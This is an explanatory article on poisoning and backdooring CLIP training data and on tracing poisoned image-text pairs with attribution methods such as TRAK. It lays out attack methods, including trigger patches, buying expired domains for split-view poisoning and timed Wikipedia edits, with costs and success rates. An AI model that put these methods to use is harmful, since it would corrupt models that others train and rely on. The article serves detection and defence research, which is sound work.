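# Locating poisoned and backdoored image-text pairs in CLIP training data

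## How CLIP learns from image-text pairs, and what it means to find the responsible ones

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that matches pictures with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from publicly available internet sources, with no hand-made labels. Developers now use it to classify images and as a component of other systems, including some image generators.

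CLIP's training pairs pass from the web to the learning algorithm without human review, as Carlini and Terzis (2021) pointed out in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They showed that an attacker who controls a tiny part of the data can decide how the model classifies certain images. A poisoned pair is an image-text pair that an attacker has added or altered to teach the model a wrong association. If the model learns that association, someone has to find the responsible pairs among millions of ordinary ones. The difficulty depends a good deal on the loss that CLIP minimises in training.

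### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same size. These lists, called embeddings, are vectors in one shared space. CLIP scales every embedding to unit length, so the dot product of an image embedding and a caption embedding equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

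Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of $N$ pairs CLIP computes all $N \times N$ similarities between images and captions. Only $N$ of them belong to real pairs, and training tries to raise those while lowering the other $N^2-N$. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

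The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$ out of all the images. The loss is called symmetric because it treats both directions alike. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities depend on differences in similarity. When $\tau$ is small, a pair with only slightly higher similarity than the others gets a probability near 1. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable. They used batches of 32,768 pairs.

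A batch of three is enough to see the mechanism. Suppose that it holds a photo of a dog, a photo of a church, and a street scene with a small checkerboard patch in the corner, which an attacker has captioned "a banana on a plate". Partway through training the similarities might look like this (the numbers are invented, and $\tau$ is 0.1):

| Image | "a dog running on a beach" | "an old stone church" | "a banana on a plate" | Probability of its own caption |
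|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Church | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Street scene with patch | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Probability of the caption's own image | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.33 | |

For the dog, the calculation is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{0.5}+e^{0.5}) \approx 0.86$. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the six probabilities. It is 0.66 here, and the poisoned pair accounts for more than three quarters of it. Training lowers the loss, so in this batch it pushes hardest to raise the similarity of the poisoned pair. If the similarity between the patched street scene and the banana caption rises to 0.30 and everything else stays the same, the loss drops to 0.24. The formula does not distinguish a false caption from a true but unusual one.

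That drop can happen in two ways. The image encoder can move the patched picture's embedding towards bananas, or the text encoder can move the caption's embedding towards street scenes. Only the first helps an attacker who wants images misclassified. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions that mention the target, so that shifting the poisoned image's embedding would be simpler than shifting the embedding of every caption.

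Unlike in an ordinary classifier, each pair in a CLIP batch serves as a wrong answer for the others, so removing one also changes the loss of the rest. In the table, CLIP matches the church caption to its own image with a probability of only 0.69, partly because the street scene also resembles a church. Removing the poisoned pair from the batch raises this probability to 0.92.

### From a caption to a class

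CLIP has no built-in list of categories. To make a classifier out of it, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a banana" or "a photo of a church", and embeds them all. For a new image $x$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k \mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{m} e^{s(x,t_m)/\tau}}$$

where $t_k$ is the caption for that class and $s$ the cosine similarity. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model has seen no labelled examples of the task. It is the image-to-caption half of the training loss, with class captions in place of the captions in the batch. If the patched street scene now has similarities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 with the captions for dog, church and banana, the classifier gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and its answer is "banana".

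The wording has a modest effect on accuracy. Radford and colleagues noticed that the text paired with a web image is rarely a single word. They found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label. Averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

Researchers usually measure attacks on CLIP at this point, which the attacker does not control. In their backdoor experiments, Carlini and Terzis took the captions for the poisoned pairs from existing training captions and did not assume that the attacker knew the test prompts. The investigator's query, the model output to be explained, may therefore be a patched image matched to "a photo of a banana" even though no poisoned pair contains that sentence. A text search for "banana" would probably find the poisoned pairs,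 along with every clean pair whose caption contains the word.

Developers can also discard the captions and train a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in the zero-shot classifier but fail in one trained on the embeddings, so it helps to reproduce the fault in the setting where it first appeared.

### Backdoors, targeted poisoning and clean labels

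A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels on images of 224 by 224, which is about half a percent of the area. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) give the general formula $x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m)\odot x$, where the mask $m$ sets how much of the trigger $\Delta$ replaces the original image $x$ at each pixel. Depending on the mask, the trigger can be a solid patch or a faint picture blended over the whole image. The attacker adds the trigger to many different images and gives them captions about the target, which in these experiments is often "banana". A model trained on these pairs should then classify any image with the trigger as a banana.

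Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen image without using a trigger. The attacker repeats that image in the training data with various captions about the wrong class. The model still classifies other images correctly, so the fault doesn't show until someone submits that image.

In both attacks the caption normally contradicts the image. A clean-label poison is a poisoned pair whose caption still fits its image. Huang and colleagues made such pairs by adding the patch, a small square in the corner, only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas. A reviewer who compared image and caption would find nothing wrong except the patch. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes other poisoning and backdoor attacks, which rely on crafted captions.

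The poisoning rate is the share of training pairs that are poisoned, so 300 poisons among three million pairs is a rate of 0.01%. The attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Targeted poisoning has only one test image per attack, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted how many misclassified their chosen image.

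Papers report the ASR alongside clean accuracy, the accuracy on untouched images, because a successful attack leaves clean accuracy intact. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, a patch backdoor reached an ASR of 100% in a model with a clean accuracy of 17.0% on ImageNet. The clean accuracy was low because they trained the model on CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web images. OpenAI's best CLIP model, trained on 400 million pairs, reached 76.2%. Much of what researchers know about poisoned CLIP models comes from small models like the one Huang and colleagues trained.

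### Tracing and screening

An investigator can start from an observed failure or from a suspicion. Tracing starts from a misbehaving output and identifies the training pairs that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, formulated this task for ordinary classifiers as the "poison traceback problem". Their investigator has the misclassified input, the wrong output, the model, the training procedure and all the training data, but does not know the type of attack or the number of poisons. Tracing covers only the observed incident, so if a second attacker has planted a different backdoor in the same model, tracing the first leaves that backdoor in place. Records of where each example came from can then lead to a bad data supplier or a compromised server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) applies tracing to models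 that many participants train together, and traces the attack to a participant.

A misclassification needs checking before it is traced to training data. Shan and colleagues note that it may come from ordinary inaccuracy or from an input altered to fool a clean model. This matters a great deal for a CLIP model that gets five out of six images wrong. One photo misclassified as a banana is then weak evidence of poisoning, and much better evidence would be fifty unrelated photos that are all classified as bananas once they carry the same patch.

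In screening, the defender suspects a dataset but knows of no misbehaviour. Huang and colleagues assume a defender who controls training but does not know the trigger, the target, the poisoning rate or which pairs are poisoned, and who wants a suspicion score for every pair. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, assume a defender who knows about as little but also has pretrained encoders. Screening therefore has to rely on a general difference between poisoned and clean pairs, and an attacker who knows what the screener looks for can try to avoid it.

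Screening can also catch unintended backdoors. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar images in CC3M with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. From a model trained on CC3M, they recovered a pattern, apparently not planted by anyone, that acted as a trigger for this caption on 92% of ImageNet test images.

Neither search replaces the other. Screening can stop an attack before training, whereas tracing works only once the damage is visible. But as Shan and colleagues observe, screening doesn't catch an attacker who breaks into the server after the filter has run.

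### Attribution as removal

To say that a pair "caused" an output, one needs a comparison. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the model's predictions would change if a training point had not been there. Write $f(q;\theta)$ for the model's output on the query $q$, for instance how strongly it matches a triggered image to the banana caption, and $\theta(S)$ for the parameters that result from training on the dataset $S$. The attribution of pair $z$ is then

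$$a(z) = f(q;\theta(S)) - f(q;\theta(S\setminus\{z\}))$$

A positive value means that the match would weaken without the pair, and a negative value means that it would strengthen. The sign convention varies between papers. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) follows the one used here, while Koh and Liang's basic formula gives the effect of extra weight on the loss, so helpful examples have negative values. Definitions of influence also vary, and the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes some of them as orthogonal to one another.

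Measuring each pair's effect directly, by retraining the model without it, is impractical. Carlini and Terzis needed roughly 100 GPU-hours to train one model on CC3M, so retraining once for each of its three million pairs would take 300 million GPU-hours, or some 34,000 years on a single GPU. Random variation between training runs would probably hide the effect of one pair anyway. In practice, investigators use an attribution score, which estimates how much one training pair contributed to one model output.

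Even an exact value of $a(z)$ could mislead, because poisons work as a group. Shan and colleagues stress that an attack needs a critical mass of poisons, and any beyond that seem to be redundant. On datasets of fewer than a million pairs, Carlini and Terzis got the same success with 75 poisoned pairs as with 300. Removing any one of the 300 should leave the backdoor working as before, so every poison would have an attribution near zero, yet removing all of them would end the attack. Most attribution methods estimate a group's effect by summing its members' scores, which would be badly wrong here. An investigator therefore needs to consider the effect of removing a whole set of pairs.

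The training examples that most resemble a query are also not necessarily the ones that cause the model's behaviour on it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *TRAK*, using CLIP models trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each of 100 image-caption pairs from outside the training data, they removed 400 training examples, retrained from scratch, and measured how far the similarity between the image and its caption fell. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space lowered it by 0.11. Removing the 400 with the highest scores from TRAK, an attribution method that uses randomly projected gradients from several trained models, lowered it by 0.36. In one case the nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score. Judged by the effect of removing examples, resemblance is a poor guide to cause, at least in clean models.

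Searching for lookalikes may work better with a poisoned model. After poisoning 0.01% of the data, Carlini and Terzis found that two images with the trigger had a typical similarity of 0.78 in the model's embedding space, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images. The attack had pushed the triggered images together, so the neighbours of a triggered query could well include the poisoned examples.

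A pair can also contribute to the behaviour without being poisoned. A patched photo can match "a photo of a banana" only because thousands of clean pairs taught the model what the word means, and some of those may deserve high scores. An attribution method can therefore identify causes correctly and still rank clean pairs at the top. Park and colleagues saw something similar in a language model. Removing the texts that TRAK picked out lowered the model's accuracy on a set of facts by 34%, while removing the texts that state those facts lowered it by 12%.

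### Recall, precision and AUC

When researchers plant the poisons themselves, they know which pairs are poisoned and can measure how well a search finds them. Recall is the share of poisons that the search flags, and precision is the share of flagged pairs that are poisons. Many methods only rank the pairs and leave the cut-off to the user. Researchers usually evaluate these methods by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

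AUC overstates how useful a detector is when poisons are rare. For a patch backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the best detectors that Huang and colleagues tried had an AUC of 0.9986. At that AUC, in a collection of three million pairs with 300 poisons, the average poison would rank below about 4,200 clean pairs, fourteen times the number of poisons. Chen and colleagues add a stricter measure, the share of clean pairs that a detector flags by the time it has caught every poison. For their detector, this share averages 5.79% over several attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In a collection of three million pairs, catching all 15,000 poisons would then mean also flagging about 173,000 clean pairs, a precision of 8%.

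Whether 8% is bad depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants a safe training set can accept losing clean pairs. In tracing, Shan and colleagues demand high precision because a false positive can become a false accusation. Low recall is dangerous in both cases, and even 75% can count as low. A search that finds 225 of 300 poisons leaves 75 behind, and on a dataset of under a million pairs, the attack of Carlini and Terzis worked as well with 75 poisons as with the full set.

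## How poisoned pairs enter a web-scale dataset, and how few are needed

The largest open collections of image-text pairs do not include the images. LAION, a non-profit that has published several of them, distributes only captions and web addresses, and its *Questions, answered* explains that the images stay on the public web. Anyone training a CLIP model on such a list has to download the images first. LAION-5B lists more than five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing them would also raise copyright and privacy problems.

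But a web address can return a different picture next year. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this. The curator saw one image when compiling the list, and the person who trains the model downloads another. The simplest method is to buy an expired domain name. Owners lease domain names for short periods, and if they stop paying, anyone can buy the name and decide what every address under it returns. The buyer doesn't need to know when someone will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new images.

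The list already contains the captions, so a pair poisoned this way combines a genuine old caption with a new image. Filtering by the curator doesn't help. LAION, for instance, used an existing CLIP model to remove pairs whose image and caption weren't similar enough, but it ran that check on the original image.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which of the expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, left out those that a speculator already held, and worked out what share of the images an attacker could control for $1,000. Seven of the ten were image-text datasets:

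| Dataset | Released | Pairs (millions) | Images on expired domains | Images buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | not given |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
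| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | at least 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | at least 2 |

The other three were collections of faces, and the oldest of them, PubFig from 2010, had 6.48% of its images on expired domains. More links expire as a dataset ages, but a new dataset can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to compile.

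Carlini and colleagues estimated that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The estimate includes images with any caption, but an attacker with a particular target can use only those whose captions suit that target.

To check whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every image request with "not found", and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, and if at least half of that address's requests to those domains were for images in that dataset. Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

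The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They looked for domains whose ownership and images had both changed since the dataset's release. In CC3M they found one, which belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was less thorough. By August 2022, 183 million of its images, spread over 4.2 million domains, differed from the originals. The researchers examined only a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes, so they could have missed a small attack from an obscure domain.

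### Checking images against a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the code completely. Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish the hash of every image, so that a downloader can discard any image that no longer matches. This stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize, crop and recompress them. The researchers had the original CC3M files from 2018 and compared them with a download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those had the same hash. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small edits, would keep more images, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until it passes.

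The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no flaw in an established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. Both points seem fair, because the checks were well known but hardly anyone used them, partly because using them means losing data.

Carlini and colleagues report that maintainers have added image hashes to CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes, and LAION cannot change old releases that circulate by torrent.

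LAION (2024) reports that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 in response to the study. In December 2023, LAION withdrew the dataset after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION then compared its stored hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Hashes cannot locate poisoned pairs in the same way because nobody has a comparable list of known poisons.

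The hashes protect only users who check them. According to its documentation on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, *img2dataset* doesn't verify hashes unless the user turns this on. The documentation recommends the check to users who "want to be extra safe", and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

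The download records may still help someone who already has a poisoned model. By default, img2dataset saves each image's web address and a hash of the file as it arrived. A changed hash alone is weak evidence of poisoning, since 1.8 million harmless-looking changes turned up in CC3M. A changed image on a domain that recently got a new owner is a much better lead, and poisons bought in bulk would cluster on a few such domains. However, the hashes may not be comparable with LAION's, because img2dataset records SHA-256 by default and LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1. (Carlini and colleagues describe LAION's published hashes as SHA-256.) If the functions do differ, the investigator can't compute the missing hashes afterwards, because img2dataset also resizes and recompresses the images it stores.

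### Poisons that were there from the start

A matching hash shows only that the image is the one the curator saw. If an attacker put the poisoned image and its caption on a website before the crawl, the hash will match. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis considered such an attacker, who can add pairs with any image and any caption, and remarked that anyone able to post images online could attempt it. This attacker can't be sure that the crawler will find the page or that the pair will survive the curator's filters, whereas someone who buys an expired domain knows that its addresses are already on the list.

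Carlini and colleagues see no simple protection against such poisons. They suggest that a developer might trust a pair only if it appears on many websites, which would force the attacker to control many sites. They did not test this filter, and it would discard every picture that appears in only one place.

Some datasets consist of snapshots instead of links, and an attacker can poison these with edits made just before the snapshot. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot preserves any that is still on the page. English Wikipedia's articles are copied in a fixed order on known dates, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could get into the snapshot for 6.5% of articles, although blocks on suspicious editors would probably prevent an attack on that scale.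 They made no edits themselves. This risk mostly concerns language models, which train on Wikipedia's text, but some image-text datasets also link to pictures from its articles.

### How few poisons are enough

Carlini and Terzis gave the first demonstration that poisoning works on models like CLIP. They trained CLIP with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CC3M and on a 15-million-image subset of YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs. They used batches of 1,024 pairs and trained for 30 epochs, meaning 30 passes through the data. Carlini and colleagues later tried targeted poisoning on LAION-400M. The main results were:

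| Attack | Dataset | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | CC3M | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% | Carlini and Terzis |
| Targeted poisoning | YFCC subset | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% | Carlini and Terzis |
| Backdoor with a patch | CC3M | 300 | 0.01% | 50% | Carlini and Terzis |
| Targeted poisoning | LAION-400M | 1,000 per image | 0.00025% | 60% | Carlini and colleagues |

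A targeted attack succeeded if the model put the chosen image into the attacker's class out of 1,000, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. The backdoor needed a hundred times as many poisons as the smallest targeted attack, which makes sense because the model has to learn to respond to the patch on any picture, whereas a targeted attack only requires it to memorise one. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

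The experiment on LAION-400M addresses two limitations of the earlier ones, in which the attacker wrote the captions and the datasets were small. In their own copy of the dataset, the researchers left the captions unchanged and replaced only images that an attacker could have controlled for $1,000 in total. They targeted twenty pictures at once in a single model. Ten of the attacks aimed to have a picture assigned to the wrong object class, and six succeeded. The other ten aimed to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a harmless picture as explicit, and nine succeeded.

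These results show that the attack works at this scale, but not how few poisoned pairs it needs, because Carlini and colleagues tried only one number. They also picked object classes that appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains, so an attacker with a rarer target might not find enough suitable captions. They did not test a backdoor, so any claim that a few hundred triggered images would be enough among 400 million pairs is an extrapolation.

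Carlini and Terzis have some evidence on that from smaller datasets. Counting successful backdoors takes many trained models, so they used a cheaper measure, which they called the backdoor z-score. It compares how similar two images are to the model with the trigger and without it:

$$z = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{trigger}} - \bar{s}_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{trigger}}$ is the average cosine similarity of two images that both carry the trigger, $\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}$ is the average for images without it, and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ is the standard deviation of those clean similarities. (The formula in their paper divides by the variance, but they describe the score in standard deviations.) A score near zero means the model has not learned to group images by the trigger.

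With 300 poisons, the score stayed about the same whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or three million, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisons, the backdoor weakened once the dataset reached two million pairs. So within this range the number of poisons seems to matter more than their share, but a small number can become too diluted as the dataset grows. The targeted results fit this pattern less well, since 15 poisons in YFCC did worse than three in CC3M, although the two datasets differ in more than size.

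If 300 poisoned pairs are enough in a dataset of any size up to three million, a larger dataset makes each of them harder to find without weakening the attack. Larger models also learned the backdoor more reliably. A model with one million parameters never learned it, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million learned it every time, with scores between 5.1 and 5.9. The image encoders in current use generally have more than 30 million parameters.

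### Why contrastive training needs so few

Carlini and Terzis compare their 0.01% with earlier attacks on supervised classifiers, which learn from images with fixed labels. Those attacks had to poison about 1% of the data on average. Part of this hundredfold gap exists because the supervised attacks were clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct. People check the labels in curated datasets and would notice a wrong one. Nobody checks the captions in a web scrape, so the attacker can pair an image with a false caption, which teaches the association much more directly. Semi-supervised learning, where most of the training images have no labels, is a closer comparison. A targeted attack there needed 0.1% of the data, a thousand times the rate that worked for a targeted attack on CLIP.

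Carlini and Terzis explain the rest by memorisation. Neural networks overfit their training data, and contrastive models show a wider gap between training and test performance than supervised classifiers, so a few false pairs should be enough to teach the model a false association. They give this as a reason for their attack's design but do not test it. Their finding that larger models are easier to backdoor is consistent with this explanation, since larger models can memorise more, but they did not run the same experiment on a supervised classifier.

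The loss may explain why CLIP memorises so readily. A supervised classifier has to give the same label to thousands of pictures, which rewards it for learning what they have in common. CLIP has to pick one caption out of 1,024. When that caption is false, the original picture doesn't help, but the trigger does because it always appears with captions about the same subject. Training for 30 epochs also shows the model each poisoned pair 30 times.

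Rarity may even help the attacker. Two poisoned pairs in the same batch interfere with each other, because the loss treats each pair's caption as a mismatch for the other's image, even though both images carry the trigger and both captions name the target. At a poisoning rate of 0.01% and a batch size of 1,024, a poisoned pair shares its batch with another only about one time in ten. At the same rate, the batches of 32,768 that OpenAI used would hold more than three poisoned pairs on average, so results from small batches may not carry over exactly. None of the experiments above varied the batch size.

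CLIP is harder to attack than a supervised classifier in one respect. An attacker who poisons a supervised classifier supplies the exact label they want the model to output, but with CLIP the user chooses the class captions.

### What different poisons leave in the data

A search for poisoned pairs has to rely on something that the poisons share, and this varies a great deal from one attack to another:

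| Kind of poison | What repeats across the poisoned pairs | Does the caption fit its image? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | One picture, in identical or nearly identical copies | No |
| Patch | A small pattern on otherwise unrelated pictures | No |
| Blended | A faint second picture over the whole image | No |
| Filter-like | The same change of colour or texture | No |
| Clean-label | A trigger on pictures that do show the target | Yes |
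| Several triggers | Different patterns in different groups of pairs | Usually not |
| Text-side | A word, a sentence or a style of wording in the captions | Varies |

Targeted poisons can be hard to find, even though they repeat one picture with different captions and so look easier to spot than other poisons. There may be only three poisoned pairs, and popular pictures also appear many times on the web with different captions. Developers often remove exact duplicates before training, but this won't catch the copies if each has a little noise added, as Carlini and Terzis point out.

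Carlini and Terzis found that even a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, 16 of the roughly 50,000 in an image, had an effect. A person looking through thumbnails would miss it. The attack also worked with patches at random positions, so comparing the same corner of every image would not be a reliable way to find them.

Blended and filter-like triggers are spread across the image. Subtracting the right picture would reveal a blended trigger, but the investigator doesn't know which picture to subtract. A filter-like trigger changes only the image's overall look, without adding an object, much as a photo app does. Many clean web images have been through similar filters, so even an investigator who has worked out the trigger would also find it on clean pairs.

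Comparing each image with its caption can in principle expose most of these poisons, because their captions are false. This check misses clean-label poisons, and it produces many false alarms on a web scrape, where plenty of unpoisoned captions have little to do with their images.

When an attacker uses several triggers, the poisoned pairs share no single pattern, so tracing a failure caused by one trigger may miss the pairs that carry the others.

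Text-side poisons can leave the images unchanged. Some put a trigger in the caption, a word or sentence that later steers an image search towards the attacker's choice. Others use captions worded to attach the wrong meaning to an image. They can't enter through an expired domain because the list already fixes the captions, so the attacker has to publish them before the crawl. *ToxicTextCLIP*, from November 2025, reports success rates of up to 95.83% for targeted poisoning and 98.68% for text-triggered backdoors, and claims that its attacks get past the defences RoCLIP, CleanCLIP and SafeCLIP. When the images are unchanged, searching them alone would find nothing, so the captions need searching too.

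## Computing TRAK scores for a suspicious image-caption association

Suppose a CLIP model matches a patched street scene to "a photo of a banana". Finding the training pairs responsible by retraining the model without each pair in turn is infeasible. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) avoids this by replacing the trained network with a much simpler model. Statisticians have had a formula since 1981 for the effect of removing one example from such a model.

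### Turning the network into a logistic regression

The user first chooses an output function $f(z;\theta)$, which returns a single number describing how the model with parameters $\theta$ handles the example $z$. For ordinary classifiers, Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that class. With this choice, the usual training loss, $-\log p$, becomes $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is also the loss of logistic regression, a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of its inputs.

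A neural network is not a weighted sum, so TRAK approximates it by one in the neighbourhood of the final parameters $\theta^*$:

$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^*)+g(z)^\top(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad g(z)=\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^*)$$

The gradient $g(z)$ has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that parameter changes. The approximation replaces each training example with its gradient, and the model with a logistic regression on those gradients.

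The lists are too long to work with, since a model may have hundreds of millions of parameters. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$ with only $k$ columns, whose entries come from a normal distribution:

$$\phi(z)=P^\top g(z)$$

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma implies that this projection approximately preserves the inner products between gradients (up to a common factor), which is all the later steps need. Park and colleagues used $k=20{,}000$ for their CLIP models. In their tests on small pictures of cats and dogs, accuracy rose with $k$ and then fell, and the best $k$ was larger when they averaged over more models.

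### The effect of removing one example

At the end of training, the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out. If one example disappears, the remaining pulls no longer cancel, and the parameters would move until they did. The one-step Newton approximation estimates this move by dividing the leftover pull by the curvature of the loss. For a logistic regression with inputs $x_i$, it estimates the attribution of example $z_i$ for a query with input $x_q$ as

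$$a(z_i)\approx\frac{x_q^\top (X^\top R X)^{-1} x_i}{1-p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top (X^\top R X)^{-1}x_i}\,(1-p_i)$$

The rows of $X$ are the training inputs, and $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. TRAK uses the projected gradients as inputs and drops both $R$ and the denominator, which leaves

$$a(z_i)\approx\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the matrix of all the projected training gradients. As before, a positive score means that the output would fall without the example.

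The inverse matrix in the middle gives less weight to gradient directions that are common in the training data. Take an idealised case with two directions, one for "banana" and one for "checkerboard patch", and a query with a component of 1 in each. Suppose that 30,000 clean pairs point only in the banana direction and 300 poisoned pairs only in the patch direction. A plain inner product gives every pair the same score. With the inverse matrix, a clean pair scores 1/30,000 and a poisoned pair 1/300, a hundred times as much. Real gradients don't separate this neatly, but the example shows why a rare trigger could stand out.

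Park and colleagues tested how much each part of the formula contributes. They trained models on random subsets of the data, added up the scores of the examples in each subset, and measured how well these sums predicted the order of the models' outputs. This rank correlation is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and 0 means no better than guessing. On the cats and dogs, TRAK reached 0.499. Removing the inverse matrix lowered this to 0.056, removing the factor $1-p_i$ lowered it to 0.391, and putting $R$ back lowered it to 0.403. The denominator made no difference.

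The factor $1-p_i$, which measures how far the model still is from fitting the example, can understate the influence of poisoned pairs. A model that has memorised a poisoned pair gives it a probability near 1, so the factor is close to zero and shrinks the pair's score, even though the pair may have had a large effect earlier in training.

### Averaging over several models

Two training runs on the same data can give quite different models, and no training example explains a difference that comes from the random seed. TRAK therefore averages over $M$ models, each trained on a random subset of the data:

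$$a(z_i)=\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_{i,m})\right)\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m(q)^\top(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m)^{-1}\phi_m(z_i)\right)$$

Averaging the two factors separately worked better than averaging their product (an LDS of 0.499 against 0.416). Park and colleagues also score every example under every model, including models not trained on it. This should reduce the problem with memorised poisons, because a model not trained on a poisoned pair may fit it badly and so give it a larger weight.

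One reason to train on random subsets is to handle duplicated examples. If two examples are identical, removing one from the full dataset changes little, but removing it matters more in subsets that contain only one of them. This may not be enough for a backdoor. A random half of a dataset with 300 poisoned pairs still contains about 150, and 75 can be enough to create a backdoor, so each model trained on half the data could have a working backdoor and more poisoned pairs than it needs. Much smaller subsets might help, but they would produce worse models.

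Averaging across models is also difficult when an attack succeeds only some of the time, like the patch backdoor on CC3M. If half of the models classify the triggered image correctly, their gradients explain something other than the misclassification. It makes sense to test the query on every model first and leave out those that classify it correctly.

The last step, soft-thresholding, moves every score towards zero by $\lambda$ and sets those with magnitude below $\lambda$ to zero. It assumes that an output depends on only a few training examples. It helped on tasks with many classes but not on those with two. Someone who only wants a ranking can skip this step, because it never changes the order of the scores that remain nonzero.

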